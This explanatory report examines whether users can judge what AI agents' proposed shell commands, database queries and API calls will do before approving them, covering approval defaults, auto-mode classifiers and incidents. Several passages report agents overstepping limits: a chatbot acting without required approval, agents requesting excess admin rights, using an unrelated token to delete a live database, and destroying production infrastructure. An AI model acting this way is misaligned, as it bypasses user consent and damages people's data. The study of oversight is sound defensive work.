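# Whether users can judge the consequences of actions an AI agent proposes

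## What a user is asked to judge when an agent requests approval

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools. If a user asks it to sort holiday photos by year, for example, it creates the folders and moves the files. Before some of these steps, many agents stop and show an approval prompt, which displays the next action and asks the user to allow or deny it. The prompt is meant to let users refuse harmful actions, but it can only work if they can tell what the action would do.

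Security researchers use the word "agent" in much the same way. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) applies it to systems that combine a language model with non-AI components to call and run external tools. The non-AI components determine whether the user sees an approval prompt.

### How an action reaches the user

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to do something like move a file. That software sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and parameters. The model's reply can contain a tool call, a short structured text that names one tool and gives a value for each parameter. The software checks the tool call against the permission settings, then runs it, refuses it or shows the user an approval prompt. If the tool runs, its output goes back to the model, which produces the next tool call.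 A long task can involve dozens of tool calls.

The proposed action inside a tool call often takes one of these forms:

- A shell command is a line of text that the operating system carries out as if the user had typed it. `mv ~/Downloads/*.pdf ~/Documents/Invoices` moves the PDF files in the Downloads folder to a folder called Invoices.
- An API request is a message to another program, usually an online service, in a format that the service prescribes (API stands for application programming interface). `DELETE /calendars/work/events/8841` removes event number 8841 from a work calendar.
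- A database query reads or changes records in a database. `UPDATE customers SET plan = 'basic' WHERE last_login < '2026-01-01'` moves every customer whose last login was before 1 January 2026 to the basic plan.

Coding agents usually display the command itself, while agents for everyday tasks tend to describe the action. OpenAI says that before ChatGPT acts in a connected app, it may show a card describing the app and the proposed action, with buttons such as "Deny" and "Allow once". According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026), the card in Claude Duet, an agent that drafts messages and handles business tasks, shows the action, its destination and its content, including the recipients. Users can read such a card without understanding command syntax, but they still have to work out the consequences of the action themselves.

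### Three judgements in one click

To have good reason to press "Allow", a user must judge what the action will change, whether the task calls for it, and whether it can be undone. A user can get one of these judgments right and another wrong.

Suppose a user writes, "My laptop is full. Delete the old holiday videos, I have them on the backup drive." The agent proposes `rm -r ~/Movies/Holidays`. She has never learned shell commands, but she recognizes the folder and correctly guesses that it will disappear. `rm` deletes files without moving them to the Trash, but she assumes the folder will stay there for a while, as it does when she drags something there. So she is right about the effect but wrong about reversibility, i.e. whether the earlier state can be restored, by whom, for how long, and with how much effort or expense.

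She also has to judge whether the command does more than she asked. Her request covered only the old videos, but the command applies to the whole folder, which also holds clips from last month that she has not yet copied to the backup drive. This is overreach, an action outside what the task called for. To catch it, she has to remember what she keeps in the folder, which knowing shell syntax won't tell her.

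A professional developer looking over her shoulder would understand the command better than she does. He would know that `rm -r` removes a folder with everything in it and that the files can't be recovered from the Trash, but not which videos have copies elsewhere. Expertise in software helps a reviewer judge what an action does and whether it can be reversed. It helps much less in judging whether the action fits the task, because the person who set the task may be the only one who knows. An expert reviewer therefore can't simply replace the user.

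Some actions are also easier to reverse than others. She can spend an evening copying the older videos back from the drive, but the recent clips may need a specialist or be impossible to recover.

The same distinctions appear in real cases. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes incidents inside the company, which develops the Claude models. An employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent proposed a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. A reviewer who knew the cloud service perfectly but had not seen the request might have found nothing wrong with that command. In another incident, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. Even a beginner could understand the effect of that action, but the employee could not have fully undone it,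 because taking the page down would not have recalled copies that strangers had already made. Anthropic reports that an automated check stopped both actions.

Anthropic graded agent sessions for harm on two scales, one for the severity of the damage, including whether it could be reversed, and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Combining severity and reversibility is reasonable for counting incidents, but it hides a distinction that matters to a user deciding whether to approve an action, who may predict the damage correctly but wrongly think it can be undone.

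### Not looking and not understanding

A user can approve a harmful action because she did not read the prompt or read it but did not understand it. Product developers have written mostly about users not reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) defines "approval fatigue" as the point at which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Help Net Security quotes the company as saying of Duet that "too many requests teach people to tap through them". Michael and Roesner cite older research on software permissions in which users who faced too many prompts granted more permissions than they should have.

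The user with the holiday videos can read every character of the command, think about it for a minute, and still expect to find the folder in the Trash, because she doesn't know that `rm` deletes files without moving them there. Her mistake comes from a lack of comprehension, the ability to say correctly what an action will change, rather than from fatigue or inattention.

Some users approve a request without reading it, and others read it without understanding it. A log of approvals doesn't distinguish between the two, though timing helps a little. A user who approves after half a second almost certainly hasn't read the request, but one who approves after twenty seconds may or may not have understood it. High approval rates, such as the 97% that Anthropic reports for Claude Code, its programming agent, are consistent with either failure, and also with careful users who see mostly harmless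 commands.

Users who have stopped reading approval prompts need fewer of them, or prompts that stand out when something unusual is at stake. Users who don't understand the prompts need different information, such as a list of the files that will be deleted and a note that they can't be recovered from the Trash, or else another reviewer. Reducing forty prompts to two doesn't help a user understand what `rm` does, and adding a paragraph of explanation to all forty gives a tired user more to skip. The two problems may also reinforce each other, because people who never understood the prompts have little reason to keep reading them, but this is a conjecture about motive that approval rates alone can't confirm.

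Another approach is to limit the harm a mistake can do by running commands in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can access. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives the example of a photo-organizing task in which commands may read and change files in the Pictures folder but have no network access. The user then doesn't have to judge whether a command will upload the photos, but still has to judge whether it will make a harmful change inside the folder.

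### Who approves actions now

Software developers use Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot to write and run programs, and many of them can read at least a short shell command.

The same tools now reach people with other jobs. Anthropic offers Claude in Chrome, which operates web pages in the user's browser, on all its paid plans. Duet has a waitlist for subscribers to two of its individual plans in the United States. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Merges Claude Chat and Cowork for Enterprise Users* (2026) reports a product for large organizations that joins the Claude chatbot to Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Each conversation starts as a chat and moves into an agent session when the task needs code or files. Anthropic set 16 November as the date for switching it on by default in existing organizations, so office workers there can end up using an agent without deciding to.

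The availability of these agents does not show how many people without professional software training approve actions on a given day. But such people may now see approval prompts, so research on developers alone no longer covers everyone who might.

### How five commercial agents asked for permission

Michael and Roesner, of the University of Washington, tested five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in late May and early June 2026. They set up each agent in a clean environment, granted it a few permissions if any were available (access to a test Gmail account or a local folder), and gave it tasks such as drafting and sending an e-mail. They repeated the tasks under each available setting, then withdrew the permission and checked whether the agent had really lost it.

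| Agent | What the user could control | What happened during tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Prompts, but under "Needs approval" Claude sometimes went ahead without one |
| Claude Cowork, desktop agent | Permissions such as reading or deleting files in a folder | Prompts; once granted, a permission stayed with that session and the app offered no way to revoke it |
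| ChatGPT, chat mode | Each action as it came up; no approval in advance | A prompt for every action that fell under a permission |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | No permissions for its remote browser | No prompts, even for opening Gmail |
| Codex, desktop agent | Prompts, or automatic review for the whole session | Prompts by default; automatic review only if the user switched it on |

The finding about the Claude chatbot is the most awkward for anyone who relies on approval prompts. With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an e-mail draft without asking, and the browser's log showed the tool call tagged `approvalRequired: false`. When asked why, Claude responded that it had inferred permission from the request. The researchers reproduced the behavior at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. A draft is minor and easy to delete, but the software decided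 that the task called for one even though the setting told the user that the decision was hers.

Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents tend toward one of two extremes, either prompting users often, which gives them control but a lot of work, or deciding automatically in ways users can hardly see or influence. They compared the products with 21 systems, mostly from academic papers, and found the products better in one respect, since most let users change their permissions later. The sample of commercial agents is small and covers two companies. Because the software is closed, the researchers could observe what each agent did but not the rules behind it. They also ran their tests before the largest change of default so far.

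### Approval defaults since August 2026

In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) described a default that required the user's approval for every file write and shell command. It also introduced auto mode, in which software makes those decisions. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, *PSA*, 2026). Anthropic justified the change in part with an experiment in which paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%.

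In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, the classifier, checks actions before they run and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same plans the following week, extending the change from programmers to office and home users. The change to Claude Code is now also broader than the one announced in August. According to Anthropic's documentation, from version 2.1.283 interactive terminal sessions and sessions in the code editor VS Code start in auto mode on every plan, including access through other companies' clouds. Organizations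 with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, still start in manual mode. Users who had saved another mode generally keep it, and user-written rules that force a prompt still apply.

Other developers offer automated review and leave the choice to the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presented OpenAI's version in April, in which a separate agent approves or denies actions that would cross the boundary of the Codex sandbox. OpenAI's Chinese-language guide *权限* ("Permissions") still recommends "Ask for approval" for most tasks, and users of the desktop app have to enable automatic review in the settings before they can select it. Under "Ask for approval", Codex edits files in its workspace and runs routine local commands without asking, but it asks before it uses the internet or goes beyond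 the workspace.

OpenAI says Codex always asks the user before calling a connected app's tool if that tool is labeled destructive. That prompt therefore depends on whoever wrote the label.

On 26 October, GitHub, the code-hosting company, made "assisted permissions" generally available in Copilot (GitHub, 2026). In this opt-in mode, a language model approves requests it classifies as clearly safe, and the user decides the rest. Claude's auto mode instead blocks actions it classifies as risky, and Claude often finds another way without asking the user.

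Automated approval is also no longer limited to single actions. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* describes a beta service in which agents approve routine changes to a team's code under a policy the team has written, and send riskier changes to a person.

Under all of these arrangements, people see fewer prompts, and the remaining ones are arguably harder to judge. Duet requires approval for each payment, no matter how many the user has approved before. Auto mode is the default for the browser panel that runs Cowork, but Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* tells users to stay close, or consider returning to manual approval, when the work involves money, messages sent in their name or important files.

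## Why the text of a command or query does not settle what it does

The command that would have deleted the holiday videos, `rm -r ~/Movies/Holidays`, is among the easiest shell commands to read. It names one folder, and the computer only has to fill in the `~`, which stands for the user's home folder. Many proposed actions contain variables, wildcards or the name of a script stored elsewhere, and what these mean depends on the state of the machine when the action runs. Approving the same line on two computers, or on two different days, can therefore produce different results.

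### What a shell does before a command runs

A shell is the program that reads command lines and starts the programs they name. The GNU Project's *Shell Operation*, part of the manual for the widely used shell Bash, describes what happens to a line:

1. The shell reads the line.
2. It breaks the line into words and operators such as `>`, using the quotation marks to decide where a word ends.
3. It groups the words into commands.
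4. It performs expansions, which replace parts of the words with other text.
5. It sets up redirections, which connect a command to the files it reads from or writes to.
6. It runs the command.
7. It may wait for the command to finish and collect its exit status, a number that signals success or failure.

An approval prompt shows the line as it is at step 1, but the program that carries out the command, such as `rm`, receives what is left after step 5.

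Most of the changes happen in step 4, and their order matters. According to the GNU Project's *Shell Expansions*, Bash fills in variables and the output of nested commands before it splits the results into words. It then replaces wildcards such as `*` with the names of matching files, and finally removes the quotation marks.

Greenberg and Blatt (2019), in *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell*, describe a folder that contains the files `a`, `b` and `c`, and a variable `x` that holds the text `a b`. The command `ls $x` lists two files, `a` and `b`, but `ls "$x"` looks for a single file called `a b` and reports an error. They warn that expansion can easily give a command too many or too few arguments. The POSIX standard, which Bash and similar shells largely follow, also leaves gaps. Greenberg and Blatt counted 70 relevant uses of the word "unspecified" in it and 17 of "undefined".

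A command normally runs with the permissions of the user who started the shell. On a personal laptop, those permissions usually allow it to delete every document and photo the user owns.

### An empty variable

In January 2015, users of the game store Steam found that its Linux start-up script could erase their files. bit-tech's *Steam for Linux hit by file-deletion bug* (2015) traces the problem to this line:

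`rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*`

The added `-f` suppresses confirmation prompts. `$STEAMROOT` should have held the path of Steam's data folder. If that path was `/home/ana/steam`, the line would delete the folder's contents. But if the folder was missing, the variable was empty, and `"$STEAMROOT/"*` became `"/"*`. A lone slash means the root of the disk, so the star matched the top-level folders of the system.

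The quotation marks around the variable stop the shell from splitting its value at spaces, but they can't supply a missing value. One user reported losing all the files he owned on the machine, including those on a 3-terabyte external backup drive that was connected at the time. File permissions protected the operating system's files. The user with the holiday videos could lose both copies in the same way if her backup drive were plugged in.

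*Treating / specially*, from the GNU Project, explains that the GNU version of `rm` normally refuses to delete the root directory, `/`. This safeguard doesn't cover `/*`, because the shell replaces it with a list such as `/bin /etc /home` before `rm` runs, and `/` isn't on that list. In *Bug*, Swinford (2021) complained to the GNU Project that a similar command, `rm -rf /*/*`, ran although `rm -rf //` produced a warning. The maintainers closed the report because `rm` had worked as specified. That is a fair defense of `rm`, but whoever approves the command still has to notice what it will delete.

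### A space in a folder name

Suppose the videos are in a folder called "Old Holidays" and the agent proposes `rm -r ~/Movies/Old Holidays`. The shell splits the folder's name at the space, so `rm` receives two names. It deletes `~/Movies/Old`, if it exists, and then any folder called `Holidays` inside the current folder. The intended folder is not deleted. A reader who knows the rule can see that the quotation marks are missing.

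The mistake is harder to spot when the space is inside a variable. Apple's installer for iTunes 2 had this problem in 2001. Benson (2001), in *Has a Debian developer ever unintentionally wiped out user files like Apple?*, reproduces the line that removed the old version:

`rm -rf $2Applications/iTunes.app 2> /dev/null`

Here `$2` stood for the location of the user's disk. 512 Pixels' *The Terrible Tale of iTunes 2* explains that the script didn't allow for spaces in disk names, especially at the beginning. If a disk was called `Photos 2001`, its path, `/Volumes/Photos 2001/`, would be split at the space, and `rm` would receive `/Volumes/Photos` and `2001/Applications/iTunes.app`. If the user also had a disk called `Photos`, the command would erase it. The `-f` makes `rm` ignore the second name if nothing matches it, and `2> /dev/null` discards error messages. The line worked as intended on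 disks with no space in their names.

The user also couldn't tell from the line whether the files could be recovered. The Los Angeles Times' *Disastrous Bug Yields Key Lessons* said that file-recovery software could restore the erased drives, because deletion removes only the record of where a file is stored. The GNU Project's *rm* manual also says that recovery is usually possible. But many solid-state drives clear deleted data soon after deletion, so the chance of recovery depends partly on the kind of drive in the machine.

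### A reading command that empties a file

The command `cat` prints the contents of files, and many users would regard it as safe. The Open Group (2018), which publishes the POSIX standard, gives an example in which it isn't:

`cat doc doc.end > doc`

The command `cat doc doc.end > doc` erases the original text of `doc`, although it looks as if it joins two files and saves the result in the first. The shell sets up redirections before it runs the command, and `>` cuts an existing file to zero length, so the text is gone before `cat` starts. To add `doc.end` to the end of `doc`, the user needs `cat doc.end >> doc`. The GNU Project also documents a Bash option, `noclobber`, that makes `>` fail if the file already exists, so the same command can erase the file's text on one machine and produce an error message on another.

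Some commands can overwrite files without redirection. shmulc, a blogger who looks for security bugs, points out that `sort` has an option for naming an output file, and that `uniq`, which removes repeated lines, writes its output to a second file if one is named. A user who tells an agent to "always allow" `uniq` therefore lets it overwrite files.

Lists of forbidden commands have a similar weakness. shmulc cites research on 1,709 lists that people wrote to block commands by name. Depending on the operation, 69% to 98.6% of the lists meant to block it missed at least one command that could perform it. The research didn't test lists of allowed commands, as shmulc notes, so the percentages don't measure how often an "always allow" setting goes wrong.

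### Commands that run whatever a file contains

JavaScript programmers often use `npm run build` to prepare a project for use. npm, a tool for managing JavaScript packages, looks up the `build` entry in the project's `package.json` file and passes the text it finds there to a shell, so the command itself doesn't contain the build instructions.

The command `npm run build` runs whatever the project's `package.json` file lists under "build". That entry might be `tsc`, which translates the source code into JavaScript. If someone later changes it to `rm -rf ../shared && tsc`, the same command first deletes a neighboring folder. The approval prompt shows `npm run build` in both cases, so users would have to open the file each time to judge the command properly.

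The agent itself may have changed `package.json`. Codex can edit files in its workspace without asking, so it could rewrite the `build` entry, perhaps only because the task called for a new build step, and then propose the familiar command. A developer who read the file before that edit would be relying on an old version.

shmulc gives other examples of the same arrangement. Git, the version-control system, can run small programs called hooks whenever someone saves a set of changes with `git commit`, so whoever can write to a hook decides what the next commit will run. Installing a package with `npm install` can also run a script that the package's author supplied. Users can turn such scripts off, but some packages then fail to install properly. With online services the instructions are further out of reach, since the service's own code determines the effects of a request and the user usually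 can't read it.

A folder can also point to files stored elsewhere. In September 2026, TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reported that a developer had asked Claude Code to rebuild a test copy of his files. The copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to other locations, in this case his live files. The agent followed them while cleaning up and deleted about 55,550 files, when it should have deleted only about 7,300. The figures are hard to check because the account rests on a single Reddit post that has since disappeared, but the mechanism is familiar. The GNU manual for `rm` warns that people sometimes attach their home folder inside a temporary one, forget about it, and lose both when they delete the temporary folder.

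### Quoting errors by language models

Agents also make mistakes with quotation marks when they write these commands. In June 2026 a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, described such a mistake in a forum post, *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*. The user had asked the agent to move a folder from the desktop to another drive. After moving it, the agent tried to delete the empty original with a Windows command that had one pair of quotation marks inside another. According to the post, Windows misread the inner pair and started deleting from the root of the C: drive. The user lost about 200 gigabytes of data and had to reinstall Windows.

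Automatic execution was on, so the user saw no prompt, but a prompt might not have helped much. The command contained the correct path, and the agent had described it as "Force remove empty Desktop folder via cmd". Someone who appears to work for Cursor replied that the behavior matches a known problem on Windows. In a related thread, *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, another user argues that review would catch the error only if people mentally expanded the command "exactly like cmd.exe does". That user is building a tool to block such commands and so has an interest in making this argument, but few people could expand a command that way in the middle of a task.

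*QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models handle quoting. In each of its 56 tasks, a model writes one Bash program, for example to create a file containing an exact piece of text. A typical text includes quotation marks, a dollar sign and the word `date` between backticks. If the model simply puts this text between double quotes, the shell runs `date` as a command and inserts today's date. The researchers ran each program and checked whether the resulting files were exactly right.

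When the programs ran directly, the strongest models passed between 91% and 100% of the tasks. The researchers then ran the same programs through one additional shell. In practice, a command passes through an additional shell when it is sent to a remote computer or into a container, an isolated environment for running software. In `ssh server "echo $HOME"`, for instance, the user's shell fills in `$HOME` before sending the command, so the server prints the path of the home folder on the user's laptop.

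The extra shell lowered the success rate by 55 to 73 percentage points for all eight model configurations. Of the 415 programs that worked when run directly, 292 failed when run through it. A one-sentence warning about the extra shell improved the results of six configurations, but not the two weakest. With the warning, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol passed 91.1% of the tasks, compared with 30.4% when its original programs went through the same shell. Correct escaping, which marks special characters as ordinary text, removed the problem, but only the software that adds the extra shell can apply it reliably.

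QuoteBench measures whether models can write a command, which is a different skill from predicting what someone else's command will do. Li and colleagues also built the tasks around known hazards, so the failure rates don't measure how often quoting goes wrong in ordinary use. The 292 failures are still relevant to approval because each of those programs was correct as written, so a reviewer who checked the text perfectly would have had no reason to reject it.

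ShellCheck, a program that checks the text of shell scripts for mistakes, flagged only 34.6% of the programs that failed solely because of the extra shell. Checking the exit status afterward was also unreliable. Depending on the test condition, between 23% and 47% of the failed runs returned a status indicating success.

### A delete that removes 12 customers and 1,800 other rows

Database queries can be easier to read than shell commands, because SQL, the usual query language, uses English words. Take a shop that keeps its data in three tables, `customers`, `orders` and `order_lines`, where each order line is one product in an order. An agent proposes:

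`DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_login < '2024-01-01'`

Twelve customers match. Each has 30 orders, and each order has 4 lines. What happens to the orders depends on the schema, the definition of the tables and the links between them. For each link, the designer of the database chooses what happens when someone deletes the record at the other end:

- If deletions cascade, the orders go with their customers and the order lines go with their orders. The query removes 12 customers, 12 × 30 = 360 orders and 360 × 4 = 1,440 order lines, or 1,812 rows in all.
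- If the database restricts deletion, it reports an error and removes nothing, since these customers still have orders.
- If the link becomes empty instead, the 12 customers disappear and their 360 orders stay, with no record of who placed them.

The query is the same in all three cases and mentions only `customers`.

The database's output also doesn't show whether the query deleted 12 rows or 1,812. PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, returns `DELETE 12` because it counts only the rows removed from the named table, not those removed by the cascade. MySQL and SQLite count the same way. A careful user who first counted the matching customers would also see 12. She might run the deletion as a transaction, which would let her undo it until she confirmed it, but a count of 12 would give her no reason to.

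Leaving out the `WHERE` clause makes the query apply to every customer. If the shop has 4,000 customers with the same number of orders each, `DELETE FROM customers` removes 604,000 rows when deletions cascade. A reader can catch this from the text if she knows that SQL treats a missing condition as "all rows" and doesn't report an error.

Missing values also affect what a query does, but less obviously. SQL marks a missing value as NULL, and the result of a comparison with NULL is unknown rather than true or false. `DELETE` removes only the rows for which the condition is true. If `last_login` is NULL for people who signed up and never logged in, the query above leaves their accounts in place, although those are probably the first ones the user wanted to remove.

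NULL can also change the result of a query from another table. Suppose the shop lists the customers it wants to keep in a table called `keep`, and the agent proposes:

`DELETE FROM customers WHERE id NOT IN (SELECT customer_id FROM keep)`

| Contents of `keep` | Customers deleted, out of 4,000 |
|---|---|
| The numbers of 3,988 customers | 12 |
| The same numbers and one NULL | 0 |
| Nothing | 4,000 |

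In the second case, the unknown value could be the number of any of the 12 remaining customers, so the condition is never true for them. In the third, no customer is on the list, so every customer meets the condition. An import that failed overnight could leave the table empty without changing the text of the query.

### What a reader needs besides the text

Programs that analyze commands also need information about the machine. *Caruca* (2025) describes one such program, Shseer, which searches shell scripts for errors such as the accidental deletion of a system folder. Shseer needs a description of what state files must be in before each command runs and how the command changes them. Even plain `rm ARG` removes something only if `ARG` names an ordinary file, and it fails if `ARG` names a folder or if nothing has that name.

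A person who wants to predict the effect of a proposed action may need to know:

- **The values of variables.** These have to come from the shell that the agent is using. If the user types `echo "$STEAMROOT"` in her own window, she may see a different value.
- **The current folder.** `rm -rf build` deletes whichever `build` folder is in the place where the agent is working, and the agent may have moved there several commands earlier.
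- **The contents of files and folders.** They determine which names a star matches, what `npm run build` will do, and whether a folder is really a link to another one.
- **The schema and the data.** The schema shows which deletions cascade, and the data show how many rows match and where values are missing.
- **The user's rights.** These can reach further than they appear to. On a standard Linux installation of Docker, which runs programs in containers, shmulc shows that permission to use Docker amounts to administrator access to the whole computer.
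- **The shell and its settings.** Windows and Linux treat quotation marks differently, options such as `noclobber` change what a line does, and a second shell may expand it again.

A developer with access to the machine can look up most of this in a few minutes. She would have to check again for later prompts, because the agent's actions change the files, variables and current folder.

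## API requests whose side effects their parameters do not show

An API request runs on someone else's server, which the user usually can't inspect. It can have side effects that neither the operation's name nor its visible parameters show. An omitted parameter can take an unexpected default, a deletion can spread to other records, and the service can message other people or charge the user. Requests and files can also inherit permissions that an approval prompt doesn't show, and if an agent sends a request twice, it can take effect twice.

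### Who hears about a deleted calendar event

Suppose an agent proposes `DELETE /calendars/work/events/8841`, and event 8841 is a meeting with six guests. The agent's software adds a token, a secret string that works like a password, and the calendar service checks whether the token allows the change. The service then fills in default values for any parameters the request leaves out and removes the event. It may also notify the guests, depending on those parameters.

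Google Calendar's `sendUpdates` parameter controls these notifications. Google's *Calendar API . events* lists three values: `all` notifies every guest, `externalOnly` notifies only guests outside Google Calendar, and `none` notifies nobody. The request above doesn't mention `sendUpdates`, so a user who reads it has no reason to think about notifications. Even a user who saw the parameter might not know whether guests would be emailed, because Google's *Events* describes it as off by default for new events but warns that "some emails might still be sent".

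The default can change when the request goes through another company. Nylas, which offers a single API for several calendar services, e-mails an invitation to every participant unless the program turns this off, according to Nylas documentation that a customer quotes in *Understanding `notify_participants` in the Calendar and Events API*. A reply in the same forum thread says that turning it off works for Google calendars but produces an error for Outlook, which always e-mails participants.

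Approving a card that reads "Create event: team restructuring, Thursday 10:00, 6 participants" could send six invitations or none. A user who only wanted to reserve the time before telling anyone can delete the event, but her colleagues may already have read the invitation.

### Charges and inherited access

Some requests add charges that their parameters do not show. The cloud-hosting company Railway stores customers' databases on volumes, which are rented disk space. Railway's *Backups* says that the company bills for backups by size and by the minute, so an agent that turns on daily backups increases the customer's monthly bill.

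Restoring a backup has a less obvious consequence. Railway puts the restored data on a new volume and keeps the old one in the project, disconnected from the service. Any backups newer than the restored one stay on the old volume, and wiping a volume deletes all its backups. If the agent deletes the old volume because it looks unused and probably still costs money, the user loses those newer backups.

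A user who looked this up could also get the wrong answer. Railway writes on another documentation page that restoring a backup removes all newer ones. The two pages may describe different versions of the service, but a user who finds only one wouldn't know that.

On most file-sharing services, moving a file into a shared folder also gives access to everyone who can open the folder. The request's parameters specify the file and the folder, but not the people who will gain access.

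### What HTTP means by "safe" and "idempotent"

HTTP is the protocol that web browsers and most online APIs use. Each request has a method, such as GET or DELETE, that indicates its general purpose. The current standard, RFC 9110, which the RFC Editor (2022) announced in June, describes some methods as "safe" and some as "idempotent", but neither term means that a request is harmless.

The standard, whose text Varnish's *rfc9110* reproduces, defines a method as safe if it is essentially read-only, meaning that the client neither requests nor expects a change on the server. The server may still make one. In the standard's example, a user clicks on a web advertisement and her browser sends a safe request, but the click often charges the advertiser's account. Under the standard, the client can't be held responsible for a change it didn't request.

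Services can also misuse a safe method. The standard mentions web addresses such as `page?do=delete`, which delete something when a program tries to read them. It requires the service's owner to block such deletions, because search engines and other automated programs are built on the assumption that following a link does no damage.

An HTTP method is idempotent if several identical requests have the same intended effect as one. DELETE is idempotent because repeating a request to delete event 8841 deletes nothing more. This holds even when the first request does serious harm, such as deleting a company's only database.

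| Method | Safe | Idempotent | What a request can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET | Yes | Yes | Open an advertisement and charge the advertiser |
| PUT | No | Yes | Replace an article and create a separate record of the new version |
| DELETE | No | Yes | Remove a calendar event and e-mail its guests |
| POST | Depends on the service | Depends on the service | Run a search, make a payment or delete a database |

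The standard recommends that software distinguish safe methods from unsafe ones when it shows a user possible actions. An approval prompt that followed this advice by flagging every POST request would often raise false alarms, because programs also use POST for long searches, which change nothing. IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), a draft from the body that publishes internet standards, proposes a separate, explicitly safe method for such searches, but it would help only with services that adopt it.

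### When an agent repeats a request

Idempotence matters most when a connection fails. Suppose an agent sends a POST request to book a flight and receives no answer. Perhaps the request never arrived, or the airline made the booking but its confirmation got lost. If the agent sends the request again, the user may end up with two tickets.

The HTTP standard advises programs not to repeat a non-idempotent request automatically unless they know that a repeat is harmless or can tell that the first request had no effect, but it notes that some programs guess whether a repeat is safe. ApyHub's *What Is an Idempotent Request?* describes a common solution, in which the program sends a unique code, called an idempotency key, with the request. If the service receives the same code again, it can recognize the repeat and avoid making a second booking.

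An approval prompt for the second attempt could look exactly like the prompt for the first. To judge the second request, the user would need to know whether the first one reached the airline and whether the airline's service recognizes such keys. She can check her bookings before she approves, if it occurs to her that the first attempt may have worked.

### A database deleted with its backups

In April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes reservation software for car-rental businesses. PocketOS's founder, Crane, gives a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Abdelwahab gives one from Railway, which hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

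The agent, which ran in the code editor Cursor, was working in a test environment when it encountered a problem with login credentials. It found a Railway token in an unrelated file and used it to send a POST request with this instruction:

`mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }`

Someone reading this request can see that it deletes a volume, but can't tell from the identifier whether the volume holds test data or the live database. The request also contains nothing about backups, although Railway documented in one line under "Caveats" that wiping a volume deletes its backups. The reader also can't tell whether the user can reverse the deletion. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in Railway's dashboard, but the same deletion through the API took effect immediately.

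Crane also didn't know that the token, which he had created to add and remove web domains, could delete volumes. He writes that Railway offers no way to restrict a token. Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Both agree that this token had far more access than its purpose required.

Crane first restored a three-month-old backup, which left his customers without their recent reservations. Railway later recovered the data, as Crane confirmed in a 27 April post quoted by Tom's Hardware (2026), so his earlier statement that the backups were gone was not entirely correct. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups appear unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps separate disaster backups elsewhere.

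No one approved the request, so the incident doesn't show that an approval prompt would have failed. Crane would have had a good reason to deny the request, because nothing in the task called for deleting a volume. The wording would help much less if someone did want to delete one. On 13 April, a Railway customer deleted the wrong volume and lost live data, according to the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026). A Railway employee replied that `volumeDelete` was immediate and permanent.

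Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API, so the same request now has a different effect. The change confused at least one customer, meirelon, who saw that the volumes were still listed, reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that deletions weren't working, and kept repeating the requests. Railway explained that the deletions had worked and the volumes were in their waiting period.

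### A cleanup that removed a live system

In the PocketOS case, nobody saw the request in advance. In another case two months earlier, an engineer had read his agent's plan and found it sensible. Fortune (2026) identifies him as Alexey Grigorev, and he gives his own account under the name alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

Grigorev was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources through the provider's API. Terraform uses a state file to keep track of the resources it manages. Grigorev had left this file on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and started creating duplicates. He stopped the process and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old files to his new computer.

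The agent then said it would use `terraform destroy`, since removing the resources with the program that had created them would be cleaner. Grigorev thought that was logical and let it continue. He hadn't noticed that the agent had unpacked his old files and replaced the state file, which now listed the live system of his online course platform. `terraform destroy` removed the platform's database, network and servers.

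The automated backups disappeared too, which Grigorev hadn't expected. He said the API request to the cloud provider, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had clearly specified deleting everything. That detail was in the request Terraform sent, not in the command the agent had mentioned. AWS found a copy that he couldn't see in his own AWS account and restored it after 24 hours.

Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent. He understood what Terraform does, and his reasoning would have been correct if Terraform had been using the state file he thought it was.

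### How reliably people and models label tools

Agents increasingly call services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving them tools. If each tool's name, description and parameters fully described its effects, software could translate them into plain warnings such as "sends a message" or "spends money".

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) collected 538 tools from 36 MCP servers and selected 120, including many that were ambiguous or high-stakes. Before a separate experiment with users, three people independently labeled what each tool could do, whether it handled sensitive data, and whether it affected anything beyond the user's own environment. They agreed closely, scoring 0.88 for the actions and 0.89 for the other two questions, on scales where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

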